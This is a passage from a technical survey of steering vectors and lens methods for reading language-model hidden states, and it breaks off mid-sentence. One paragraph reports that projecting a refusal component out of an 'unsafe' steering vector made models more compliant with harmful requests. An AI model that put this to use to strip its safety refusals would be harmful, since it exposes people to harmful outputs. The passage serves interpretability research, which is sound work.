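The remainder's squared length is 0.64, so 36% of the original squared length is gone. The remainder also has a negative second coordinate, although that coordinate was zero in $d$. The first coordinate contributes $+0.384$ to the dot product with $u$, so the second must contribute $-0.384$ to cancel it. If the second coordinate tracked formality, steering with the remainder could make the text less formal, even though the two original inputs were equally formal. For the same reason, translating the remainder into words could include informal ones.

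These numbers fit two different situations. In the first, the true target is $t = (0.8,-0.6)$, which is orthogonal to $u$, and a skewed dataset has mixed the two to give $d = 0.8t + 0.6u = (1,0)$. Projection then removes the confound and leaves $0.8t$. In the second, $(1,0)$ is itself the target because the two concepts overlap in the model, as anger and negative sentiment might. Projection then turns a correct vector 37 degrees away from the target. Because $d$ and $u$ are the same in both situations, the researcher cannot determine which one applies from these two vectors alone.

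The amount removed doesn't show whether projection removed a confound or part of the concept. In Xenos and colleagues' skewed dataset, projection removed about 72% of the concept vector's squared length, yet the vector steered better afterwards. This is good evidence that projection removed the confound, but the researchers had it only because they had planted the confound. Without that knowledge, a researcher would need new examples in which the concept and the suspected confound vary separately. If the remaining vector no longer distinguishes examples with the concept from those without it, projection has probably removed part of the concept.

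Removing a direction $u$ from a difference vector does not remove it from the hidden states. Adding the resulting vector $d_\perp$ to a state $h$ leaves the coordinate of $h$ along $u$ unchanged at that layer. Even projecting $u$ out of the hidden states may not remove all the information about the concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) splits each hidden state into a part inside a concept's subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The orthogonal part would contain no information about the concept under an assumption that, according to the paper, probably never holds in practice.

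### Splitting a mean difference

A researcher may suspect that a mean difference is a mixture without knowing its components. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover them. They studied the contrast between biomedical text and general instructions, and the contrast between unsafe and safe responses. They took hidden states from the layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

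The texts did not come in matched pairs, so the researchers matched each hidden state from the positive set with the most similar one from a batch of negative states and subtracted it. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that learns a set of directions and rebuilds each input from only a few of them. Theirs had 16 directions $w_k$, of which about four were active for a typical input:

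$$d_i \approx \sum_{k=1}^{16} f_k(d_i)\,w_k, \qquad f_k(d_i)\ge 0.$$

The researchers call the $w_k$ "basis vectors", but nothing in the training makes these vectors orthogonal. They explicitly do not claim that the vectors are orthogonal or linearly independent, or that the decomposition is unique. They claim that the vectors are independent in behaviour, meaning that steering with different vectors has distinguishable effects.

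To label a vector, they steered the model with it and had GPT-5.4 compare the steered responses with ordinary ones. They then used language models to discard vectors that were irrelevant to the dataset, did not match their label or duplicated another. In Qwen's later layer, the biomedical difference yielded four vectors, for cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The unsafe difference yielded vectors for topics such as hacking and explosives, but also one for statements that a request is illegal or unethical. The "unsafe" mean difference therefore included a component for rejecting unsafe requests. Projecting out this component in the earlier layer made the steered models more compliant with harmful requests, but doing so in the later layer had little or no effect.

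The researchers also measured how consistent each vector's effect was. They steered 128 responses with each vector, had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each response, and computed the average similarity of those names. The new vectors scored higher on average than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. For the unsafe contrast in Llama's earlier layer, for example, the mean difference scored 0.193 and the new vectors averaged 0.551. In the one exception, the mean difference was already narrowly about cyberattacks.

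The filter accounts for some of this, since it favours vectors with a consistent effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this by replacing the autoencoder's directions with randomly chosen individual differences. Across all the combinations, 13 of these passed the same filter, compared with 36 vectors from the autoencoder. The random differences beat the mean difference in five of the seven combinations where any of them passed, but the autoencoder's vectors beat the random differences in six of those seven.

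Singular value decomposition, an alternative to the autoencoder, finds the set of mutually orthogonal directions that best reconstructs the differences. Its vectors were about as consistent as the autoencoder's, scoring higher in five of the eight combinations, but they were less closely related to the data. The unsafe contrast gave vectors for empathy, romantic relationships and safety precautions, and in Llama's later layer the only usable vector was for the word "online". In one setting, raising the number of directions from 16 to 128 increased usable vectors from 7 to 33 for the autoencoder, but only from 7 to 11 for singular value decomposition.

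The orthogonality constraint may be responsible, though the researchers did not test this. Two related topics, such as hacking and malware, probably have overlapping directions. If an orthogonal set includes one of them, it can include only the part of the other that is orthogonal to it. Removing the rest distorts the direction, as it did when $(1,0)$ became $(0.64,-0.48)$.

The autoencoder rebuilt the mean differences with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, so little was missing from the mixture. But many different sets of directions could rebuild a vector equally well. Training with another random seed gave similar families of concepts but a different number of vectors. Language models produced and scored all the labels, and there were no human annotations to check them against.

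### Perpendicular directions and independent concepts

Projecting a direction out of a difference vector makes the cosine between them zero by construction, so that zero is not evidence of anything. Finding two directions that were already orthogonal would be more interesting, but the concepts may still not be independent.

If every hidden state in a dataset has the form $(x,x)$, the first coordinate always equals the second, even though the two axes are perpendicular. In general, the covariance between the coordinates along $u$ and $v$ is $u^\top\Sigma v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Neither this covariance nor $u^\top v$ has to be zero when the other is.

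*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that neither orthogonality nor statistical independence implies the other. One of its counterexamples uses points spread evenly over a unit sphere. Perpendicular coordinates of these points are uncorrelated but still dependent, because if one is close to 1, the other must be close to 0.

Directions that are orthogonal in one layer can also interact in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on one direction can change how strongly the network represents another that is orthogonal to it. The paper proposes a stricter criterion, representational independence, which rules this out.

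Near-orthogonality is even weaker evidence, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. It also only partly prevents interference when many features are active at once. If a hidden state is $au + bv$, its dot product with $u$ is $a + b(u\cdot v)$, so a small overlap between $u$ and $v$ adds a small error. Svozil estimates that with $k$ random features of similar size in $d$ dimensions, the total error is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of one feature's size. With 100 active features in GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, the estimate is 25%, even though any two of the directions would be nearly orthogonal.

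### The choice of inner product

All of these angles depend on the ordinary dot product, and it isn't obvious that this is the right one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective does not determine it. A model's predictions depend only on the products $\lambda\cdot\gamma$ between the last hidden state $\lambda$ and the rows $\gamma$ of the output matrix. If we replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, the products stay the same:

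$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)^\top(A\gamma) = \lambda^\top\gamma.$$

The angles do change. The matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

leaves $(1,0)$ where it is and moves $(0,1)$ to $(1,1)$, so a right angle becomes 45 degrees. Two models could therefore make identical predictions and disagree about whether two concepts are orthogonal. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. A claim about right angles makes sense only in a version that treats these two models as different.

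Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal, which they call a causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. The choice between English and French is separable from the choice between male and female, because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

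To estimate it, they assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a formula that Park and colleagues give for differences between rows of the output matrix:

$$\langle \gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C = \gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'.$$

A difference vector from the last layer is a difference between hidden states, so it transforms in the opposite way to a difference between output rows. The matching inner product is $d^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,d'$, which equals the covariance, across the vocabulary, between the scores that the logit lens gives each token for $d$ and for $d'$. Two difference vectors are therefore orthogonal in this sense when their scores are uncorrelated. Two vectors with an ordinary dot product of zero may still favour many of the same tokens.

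The choice also changes what a projection leaves behind. For an inner product with matrix $M$, the remainder is

$$d_\perp = d - \frac{d^\top M u}{u^\top M u}\,u.$$

For $d=(1,0)$ and $u=(0.6,0.8)$ as before, weighting the first coordinate four times as much as the second in the inner product changes the remainder from $(0.64,-0.48)$ to about $(0.31,-0.92)$.

Orthogonality between a hidden-state vector and an output vector does not depend on the coordinates. If $d\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))=0$, adding $d$ to the last hidden state does not change the odds of "queen" against "king", whichever $A$ we apply. Park and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, the steering direction for one concept is orthogonal in this sense to the output direction of every concept separable from it.

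Using the causal inner product amounts to whitening the output vectors, or transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, which criticizes this work and its follow-up on hierarchies of concepts, shows that almost everything looks orthogonal after whitening. Words for joy were orthogonal to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same pattern, and so did an untrained output matrix of random numbers.

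The reason is partly mathematical. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented classification of the tokens would pass the test. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but still enough that most vectors are almost orthogonal by default.

This criticism shows that finding orthogonal concepts after whitening can't confirm that the causal inner product is a good choice, but it doesn't show that the choice is bad. Park and colleagues also found that differences between matched word pairs are more parallel to a concept's direction than differences between random pairs. The default tendency towards right angles does not explain this result, because it concerns parallel vectors.

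Many uses of difference vectors fall outside the framework, which covers only the last layer and concepts that a pair of single tokens can express. According to the response, it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness this way. Researchers who make vectors orthogonal in the middle layers mostly rely on the ordinary dot product without a comparable argument for it.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for one behaviour

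In a 2024 experiment, many orthogonal vectors had the same effect on a model. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post from a research training programme, started from a vector that made a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, answer in Python code. The vector came from Mack and Turner's method, which searches for a vector of fixed length that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible when added at an earlier one.

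The author then used gradient descent to look for a second vector that, when added at layer 8, would produce the same average activations at layer 16 as the first. After every step, the author projected the new vector onto the space orthogonal to the first. Each later vector had to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Mack and Turner had used the same constraint to find vectors with different effects.

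The model has 2,048 dimensions, which allows at most 2,048 orthogonal vectors, and the search found 1,558 before the vectors began to shrink to zero. The post calls all of these coding vectors, but its other count, "over 800", is roughly the number that made the model write code. The author read the outputs and found that the vectors reliably led to code into the 800s. By about vector 1,032, most of the rest led to refusals or to answers the model would normally refuse to give. A numerical comparison of the model's next-token predictions put the change earlier, at around vector 700, but it used only one position in one prompt.

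One proposed explanation is that the model has a single true "code" direction and each vector contains a little of it. A commenter suggested that many orthogonal vectors could each have a cosine of about 0.3 with such a direction, but another pointed out that this is impossible. The squared cosines of mutually orthogonal vectors with any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so at most 11 of them could have a cosine of 0.3.

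With 800 vectors, the typical cosine could be at most about 0.035. That might still be enough, because the new vectors were longer, around 20 compared with 7 for the original. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the code direction, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1.

This explanation does not fully account for how averages of the vectors behave. If each vector has a component of 0.7 along the code direction, their mean does too, so it should also make the model write code. But when the author averaged the first 20 vectors, the model refused the request. A commenter pointed out that averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of equal length divides their length by $\sqrt n$, and that individual vectors also stopped working when the author scaled them down to length 7. When the author scaled the averages back up by $\sqrt n$, the model wrote code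 again. The vectors can therefore be combined, but the component along one direction does not seem to determine the effect by itself.

Another commenter argued that the result isn't surprising, because the layers in between can map perpendicular inputs to nearly parallel outputs. For example, the linear map $(x,y)\mapsto x+y$ sends both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to 1. The commenter checked one prompt and found that different coding vectors led to similar activations at layer 16, whereas random vectors did not. However, the search had selected the coding vectors for this similarity, so the check confirms that the search worked but doesn't explain why so many solutions exist.

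The author also considered that the model might store common features redundantly, in several orthogonal directions, so that it can use whichever interferes least with everything else. Or the vectors might be artificial inputs that exploit the network in ways that ordinary text never does. Their unusual length fits this second explanation, but the search did not penalize length, and the vectors worked across different prompts.

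The author initially thought that rarer behaviours had fewer orthogonal vectors, which would have been evidence for redundancy. After reading more outputs, they concluded that two of those behaviours, writing like an alien and posing science problems, also had about 800 each. The author suggests checking whether the vectors are strongly present in the hidden states when the model writes code without steering, but reports no result.

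Whichever explanation is right, a difference vector may still make the model write code after a researcher projects a "write code" direction out of it.

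## Reading a difference through the model's vocabulary

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying GPT-2's output matrix to individual hidden states from the middle of the network and finding that the results made sense. In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026), Du, Gao and colleagues applied the lens to the difference between two hidden states. Tuomi developed the idea into a general way of comparing prompts.

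### The procedure

For two prompts A and B, the steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$ at every layer, at the same position.
2. Subtract one from the other at each layer to get $\Delta_\ell = h_{A,\ell} - h_{B,\ell}$.
3. Multiply by the output matrix, $W_U\Delta_\ell$, which gives one score for each token.
4. Sort the tokens by score and read both ends of the list. The highest scores belong to A and the lowest to B.

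Reading a difference this way requires no training. The researcher chooses the prompts, the position and how many tokens to look at. The earlier rules about matching prompts still apply.

Before a model multiplies its last hidden state by the output matrix, it rescales that state using layer normalization. Du and colleagues apply the same step to the difference vector. Tuomi leaves it out, arguing that any constant it adds would be the same for both states and cancel in the subtraction. Tuomi reports that the top five tokens were the same either way and that only lower ranks changed. Without the rescaling, however, the lengths of difference vectors from different layers can't be compared, because hidden states grow with depth.

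### Why function words drop out

Multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so

$$W_U(h_A - h_B) = W_U h_A - W_U h_B.$$

A token's score for the difference is its score for A minus its score for B. Suppose "not" scores 12 after both prompts, while "delicious" scores 6 after prompt A, about food, and 2 after prompt B, about an animal. The logit lens ranks "not" first for both states. For the difference, "not" scores 0 and "delicious" scores 4.

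At the last layer, and ignoring the rescaling, the difference in a token's scores is the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities, plus a constant that is the same for every token. The list therefore ranks tokens by how many times more likely they are after A than after B. A token can come first even if the model would almost never write it. After "The hot dog was", for example, Phi-2's most likely next tokens are "too", "more" and "cooked", and only "cooked" is related to food.

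Common words dominate single hidden states partly because the early layers contain little information about context. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia-6.9B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and decoded its hidden states at each layer. At the first layer, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. The researchers attribute this pattern to the lack of context in early layers, which makes a common word the best prediction.

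Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens, which has an extra map for each layer, trained to match the model's final predictions. This training would also push the lens towards common words if a hidden state contained nothing useful, so they ran further tests to check that the result reflects the hidden states and not only the lens.

In Phi-2, Tuomi found the same kind of words well beyond the first layers using the ordinary logit lens. This may be partly because the same common words are likely to come next in many different texts. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) describe a representation as an average over a large body of text plus a part that comes from the particular context. Two closely matched prompts share most of the average part, so it mostly cancels in the difference between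 their representations.

### The hot dog, layer by layer

Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Tuomi subtracted the second prompt's hidden states from the first's at the words "dog" and "was". The table shows recognizable tokens from each end of the lists, and a dash means there were none.

| Word and end of list | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 |
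|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", hot-dog end | hot, molten | fried | flavor | vendor, stand |
| "dog", cold-dog end | – | Breed | – | whine, Paw |
| "was", hot-dog end | hot, fiery | boiled | tast | tast, charred |
| "was", cold-dog end | – | – | euth, Paw | grooming, shudder |

At layer 1, the lists show only that one prompt contains "hot" and the other doesn't. By layer 5, they contain words for cooked food. The animal words take longer to appear, and at "was" they first appear somewhere between layers 5 and 20. Some entries are fragments, such as "tast" from "taste" or "tasty".

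The same multiplication works on the vector that each part of a layer adds to the residual stream. At layer 4, the feedforward network's output at "dog" differed between the prompts by a vector of length 20.0, while attention's output differed by only 3.8. "Fried" appeared in the feedforward list but not in the attention list. At layer 5, one attention head at "was" put 91% of its attention on "dog" in the hot-dog prompt and 74% in the cold-dog prompt. That head's output gave "cooked" and "eaten". Tuomi interprets this to mean that the feedforward network detects the compound "hot dog" at the word "dog", and attention then copies the result to "was".

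To test this, Tuomi replaced single hidden states in the hot-dog run with the corresponding states from the cold-dog run. Replacing the state at "dog" in layer 2 reduced the probability of food words from 0.16 to 0.00, and the model generated "panting heavily". The same replacement at layer 20 reduced it only to 0.13. Replacing the state at "was" had no effect at layer 2 but reduced the probability to 0.00 at layer 20. These results are consistent with a transfer from "dog" to "was" between those layers. Tuomi treats them as a qualitative check, because later layers can compensate for a replaced state and hide its importance.

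The experiment also shows that the word lists don't indicate how much a state affects the output. At layer 20, the difference at "dog" still gave "flavor", although replacing that state hardly changed what the model wrote next. *PatchLens* (2026) similarly describes the logit lens as showing what information a hidden state contains, not what the model uses or will write.

### Two poles and one axis

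"Delicious" describes one end, or pole, of the hot-dog difference, and "grooming" describes the other. The axis is the contrast between them, "food rather than animal", and no token in the vocabulary expresses that contrast.

The words at one end of the list can't determine the axis. Let $e$ be a direction for edible things, $p$ a direction for pets and $s$ a direction for stones, all at right angles to each other. If the row for "delicious" lies along $e$, it scores equally high for $e - p$, for $e - s$ and for $e$ alone. These three vectors can be distinguished only by the words at the other end of the list. The hot-dog difference is close to $e - p$, since its positive edible component was about as large as its negative pet component, and Tuomi had to change both to switch the model's prediction from animals to food.

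Even with both lists, the researcher has to name the axis. For "He caught a cold" minus "He caught a fish", one end gave "fever", "coughing" and "flu", and the other gave "reel", "bait" and "trout". There is no ordinary word for the difference between illness and fishing. For "The steep bank was" minus "The closed bank was", the layer-24 lists were "slopes, erosion, steep" and "doors, closed, Doors". Tuomi interprets these as reflecting the two senses of "bank", but "doors" would suit a closed shop just as well, and "steep" and "closed" already appear in the prompts. "Frankfurt" at layer 20 and "branch" at layer 28 are better evidence for the financial sense.

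The axis a researcher had in mind may also be the wrong description of a difference. Tuomi wrote pairs of passages that use an adjective literally in one and metaphorically in the other. For "cold", a bucket of ice gave "Celsius" and "Fahrenheit", while a cold reception at a party gave "tense" and "mood". For "bright", a spotlight gave "blinding", while a bright class gave "gifted" and "grades". If Phi-2 marked all metaphors the same way, the difference vectors for different adjectives should point in similar directions. The vectors for "cold" and "heavy", which both become words for a mood, had a cosine of 0.58, but the vector for "bright" had cosines between 0.03 and 0.14 with those for the other three adjectives.

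Tuomi concludes that there is no single feature for figurative language, at least for these four words. The vectors mostly reflect a change of subject, from temperature to mood or from light to intelligence. The prompts partly cause this, because one ends in "The temperature was" and the other in "The atmosphere was". All six cosines between the four vectors are positive, so metaphors may still share a small component.

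### When a top-ranked token is above chance

Even a random vector gives a ranked list of tokens, so Tuomi proposes a threshold for how closely a token must align with a difference vector to stand out from chance. Tuomi measures alignment as the fraction $f$ of the difference vector's squared length that lies along the token's row in the output matrix, which equals the squared cosine between the vector and the row.

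The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose the difference vector has length 1, a fraction $f$ of its squared length lies along one token's row, and the rest points in a random direction. The vector's dot product with that token's direction is then about $\sqrt f$. In $d$ dimensions, the random part's dot product with any other token's direction has a typical size of $\sqrt{(1-f)/d}$.

There are $V$ tokens, and each could appear by chance at either end of the list, which makes $2V$ opportunities. The largest of $N$ normally distributed random numbers is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ times their typical size, so the best chance alignment is about

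$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-f)\,2\ln(2V)}{d}}.$$

The threshold $f^*$ is the value of $f$ at which this equals $\sqrt f$. Squaring both sides and solving gives

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}.$$

Phi-2 has $d = 2560$ and $V = 51{,}200$, so $2\ln(2V)$ is about 23.1 and $f^*$ is $23.1/2583.1$, or 0.89%. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.095, nearly five times the typical cosine between random directions in 2560 dimensions.

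At "was", "delicious" reached 1.9% by layer 24, about twice the threshold. In layers 10 to 16, the food tokens stayed below 0.7%. At "dog" in layer 5, "fried" topped the list at only 0.6%.

The logit lens can rank a token first even when the token's fraction is below the threshold, because it ranks tokens by dot product, which also depends on the length of each token's row. For example, a token with a fraction of 0.6% has a cosine of about 0.077. If its row has length 1.5, its dot product with a difference vector of length 1 is about 0.116. A token with a cosine of 0.10 and a row of length 1 has a dot product of 0.10, so it ranks lower even though its fraction, 1%, is above the threshold.

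The threshold is a rough guide, since it assumes a difference vector is random apart from one token, which real ones are not, and the rows of related tokens tend to point in similar directions. It also doesn't account for what the tokens mean. A top token picked at random would rarely be a word for cooked food, so "fried" is still some evidence.

A coherent list is weaker evidence the more lists the researcher looked at. Tuomi wrote all the prompt pairs by hand, published a selection from several hundred readings, and judged by inspection whether each list was coherent. Tuomi acknowledges this, and the threshold doesn't replace that judgment. One improvement would be a blind test in which someone who doesn't know which prompt pair produced each list tries to match them.

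Even a token well above the threshold describes very little of the vector. "Delicious" accounts for only 1.9% of the squared length, though other food words would account for some of the rest.

### Missing words and unfamiliar words

If the expected words do not appear, the distinction may still be in the hidden state. Tuomi repeated the hot-dog comparison in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with a different architecture. At the word "dog", the best food token ranked 60th. Averaging over five kinds of dog produced food words including "toppings" and "grill". This raised the best rank to 20th, which was still below the threshold.

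Tuomi then trained a linear probe on the same model's hidden states for food nouns such as "steak" and "bacon" and animal nouns such as "poodle" and "rabbit". The probe gave the word "dog" a 1.00 probability of being food in "hot dog" and 0.00 in "cold dog". The results in Phi-2 and Pythia-1.4B were almost identical, although the three models differed greatly in how well the food words showed up in the lists.

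The hidden state in Qwen therefore differs along a direction that separates food from animals, though the logit lens doesn't show this. It is less certain that the direction represents "hot dog" as a compound. Words such as "steak" and "bacon" usually refer to hot or cooked things, so the probe might respond partly to heat. Testing it on "hot kitten" would help settle this. The probe needed labelled examples of food and animals, whereas the word lists needed only the two prompts.

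The words that appear can vary for reasons unrelated to the distinction. Tuomi compared five versions of Pythia-410M that had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights. For each of four contrasts (sentiment, temperature, time and nationality), Tuomi compared the top ten tokens in every pair of models by dividing the number of tokens they shared by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. The average was 0.08, which means two models typically shared only one or two of their ten tokens.

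Tuomi also chose anchor words for each concept and its opposite, and checked which of the two the difference vector favoured. It favoured the right concept in all 20 combinations of model and contrast. But Tuomi measured three of the four contrasts at the word that differed, such as "hot" in one sentence and "cold" in the other, so a difference that favours hot words over cold ones is unsurprising.

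The sentiment contrast is a fairer test because the two sentences about a film ("absolutely wonderful and I" and "absolutely terrible and I") end in the same word. It succeeded in all five models. But the top tokens on the "wonderful" side included "agus", "captures" and "tails", which would make it hard to guess that the contrast was about praise. The nationality lists were much clearer, with "Alger" (presumably from "Algeria" or "Algiers") near the top in every model.

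Tuomi advises researchers to "read the axis, not the tokens", and to confirm the axis with anchor words or an intervention. This is sensible, but it limits the method. Researchers can use the word lists without knowing what to look for, which makes them attractive, but anchor words can only confirm or reject a distinction they have already thought of. The models in this comparison are small, and their lists contain many fragments, so larger models might agree more often.

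### Real and invented people

Tuomi also used difference vectors to compare what a model produces for real and invented people. Given "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the", Phi-2 continues with "Tesla coil". Given the same kind of sentence about the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche, it continues with "first practical electric motor". Both answers are specific, but in the layer-28 lists, Tesla's end contained "alternating" and "electric", while Vogelkirche's contained "Vog", "von" and "Von".

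Comparing Marie Curie with an invented scientist, Helena Brandström, gave the same pattern, with "Radiation" and "radioactive" at one end and "Brand" at the other. The pattern also held when Tuomi used an invented name with as many tokens as the real one. In that test, Isaac Newton's list contained "gravity" and "Laws", while the invented Halvard Kessler's contained "mineral" and fragments.

Entropy is a simpler measure, and it is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. It was lower for the real inventors (1.5 to 2.5) than for the fictional ones (3.4 to 6.3), but it barely separated a real mountain from a fictional one. For the height of Mount Cook, the entropy was 2.14, and Phi-2 gave the right answer, 3,724 metres. For the fictional Mount Silverhorn, in the same mountain range, the entropy was 2.36, and Phi-2 gave a made-up height of about 2,800 metres. The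 difference vector gave "volcano", "climbers" and "Peaks" for Mount Cook, but "1100", "1200" and "1300" for Silverhorn.

Tuomi's comparison of Silverhorn with Mount Everest is weaker because the two prompts mention different mountain ranges. The Everest prompt mentions the Himalayas, and the Silverhorn prompt mentions New Zealand's Southern Alps. Everest's list included "Himalaya", so some of that list may come from the prompt rather than from information about Everest stored in the model.

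In a small number of chosen examples, the lists show associations for real names and none for invented ones. Tuomi does not claim to have found a signal for hallucination. A fact missing from a list might still be present below the threshold. Nothing in the published list for Vogelkirche points to an electric motor, although the model went on to write about one.

### Reflection in reasoning models

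Du and colleagues combined word lists with steering to study why reasoning models sometimes stop and reconsider, often by writing "Wait". They made two versions of each of 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, adding an instruction that asked for "a detailed reasoning process" in one and "a concise reasoning process" in the other. They averaged the differences between the two versions at the last token of the prompt in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

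In the middle layers, one end gave words such as "detailed" and "extensive", and the other gave "concise" and "shorter". The words were clearest at layer 15 of 28 in the DeepSeek model and at layer 22 of 36 in the Qwen model. "Detailed" and "concise" are the words that differ between the prompts, so they may appear only because attention copied them to the last position. "Extensive" and "shorter" are not in the instructions, which suggests something broader than copying.

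Du and colleagues measured how much probability such words received at each layer, but they had chosen the words from the decoded lists. The rise they found in the middle layers is therefore partly a result of this selection.

Their steering experiments are stronger evidence. Adding the "detailed" direction in the early-to-middle layers (8 to 15 in the DeepSeek model, 11 to 22 in the Qwen model) shifted probability in later layers from words such as "so" and "therefore" towards "but" and "however". It also made words such as "Wait" more likely. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects. They used the word lists to guess what the direction might control and where to look for it, then tested the guess by steering.

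### Allowing for the later layers

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call it "often brittle". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarizes their reasons: the lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails completely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

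Suppose the output row for "delicious" is $(0,1)$ and the difference vector at an early layer is $(1,0)$. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, so it gives "delicious" a score of 0. If those layers add the first coordinate to the second, the difference becomes $(1,1)$ by the last layer, and "delicious" scores 1.

The tuned lens deals with this by learning a map $h \mapsto A_\ell h + b_\ell$ for each layer. Subtracting one mapped state from another cancels $b_\ell$ and leaves $A_\ell\Delta_\ell$. However, the map is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it may miss intermediate results that the model computes.

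In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which estimates what the later layers do with a vector. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. For each layer, they averaged the Jacobian from a hidden state to the last layer's states, both at the same position and at later ones:

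$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then by the output matrix ranks the words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, and the two methods give very similar results in the last few layers.

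Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "orange" across a range of layers, then the rest of the word in the final layers. When they told the model to work out $3^2-2$ instead, the lens gave "nine" and, some layers later, "seven". They found the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for this kind of problem because the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output.

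Since $J_\ell$ is a matrix, it applies to difference vectors without modification:

$$J_\ell(h_A-h_B) = J_\ell h_A - J_\ell h_B.$$

But it describes the average effect of small changes across many contexts, and the difference between two prompts may be large and may matter only in a particular context.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on one kind of difference vector. They made a vector for each concept with Lindsey's method, which subtracts the average for other concepts, and then approximated it as a nonnegative combination of 16 of the lens's token directions. This combination accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

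The 16-token part of each concept vector, though small, had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the concept for another in its hidden states. The new concept reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used only the 16-token part, and in 5% when they used the remaining 93% of the vector, scaled to the same size. The experiment measured only what the model named, so the remainder may well affect other behaviour.

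The evidence from other models is less favourable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2. Keeping only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries appeared to reverse the result at seven layers, but the top five tokens were then filler such as commas and spaces. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the Claude models, so the lens may work better in large models.

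The text used to compute the average also matters. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows that two lenses fitted on different collections of text can give different tokens for the same hidden state. To reduce the loss from averaging over very different contexts, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster.

Researchers have also used both lenses to compare two models, instead of two inputs as Tuomi does. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) takes the difference between the hidden states of a model trained to have an unusual behaviour and those of a reference model. The lists then contain words associated with what training changed.

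The Jacobian lens can find words in earlier layers than the logit lens can, but Gurnee and colleagues found its output mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network. In its basic form, it has directions only for single tokens, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several words, such as "food rather than animal".

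## Asking the model to describe the vector

If a researcher can get a model to treat a vector as a word, the model can describe the concept the vector represents in as many words as necessary. Two groups published ways of doing this in 2024. Chen, Vondrick and Mao introduced SelfIE (self-interpretation of embeddings). *Patchscopes*, by Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, described a more general framework that also includes the logit lens.

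### Replacing a word with a vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and record the vector of interest.
2. Write a target prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "What is the meaning of X?"
3. Run the model on the target prompt, and at a chosen layer replace the vector at X with the recorded one.
4. Let the model write its answer.

In the notation of Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the replacement is

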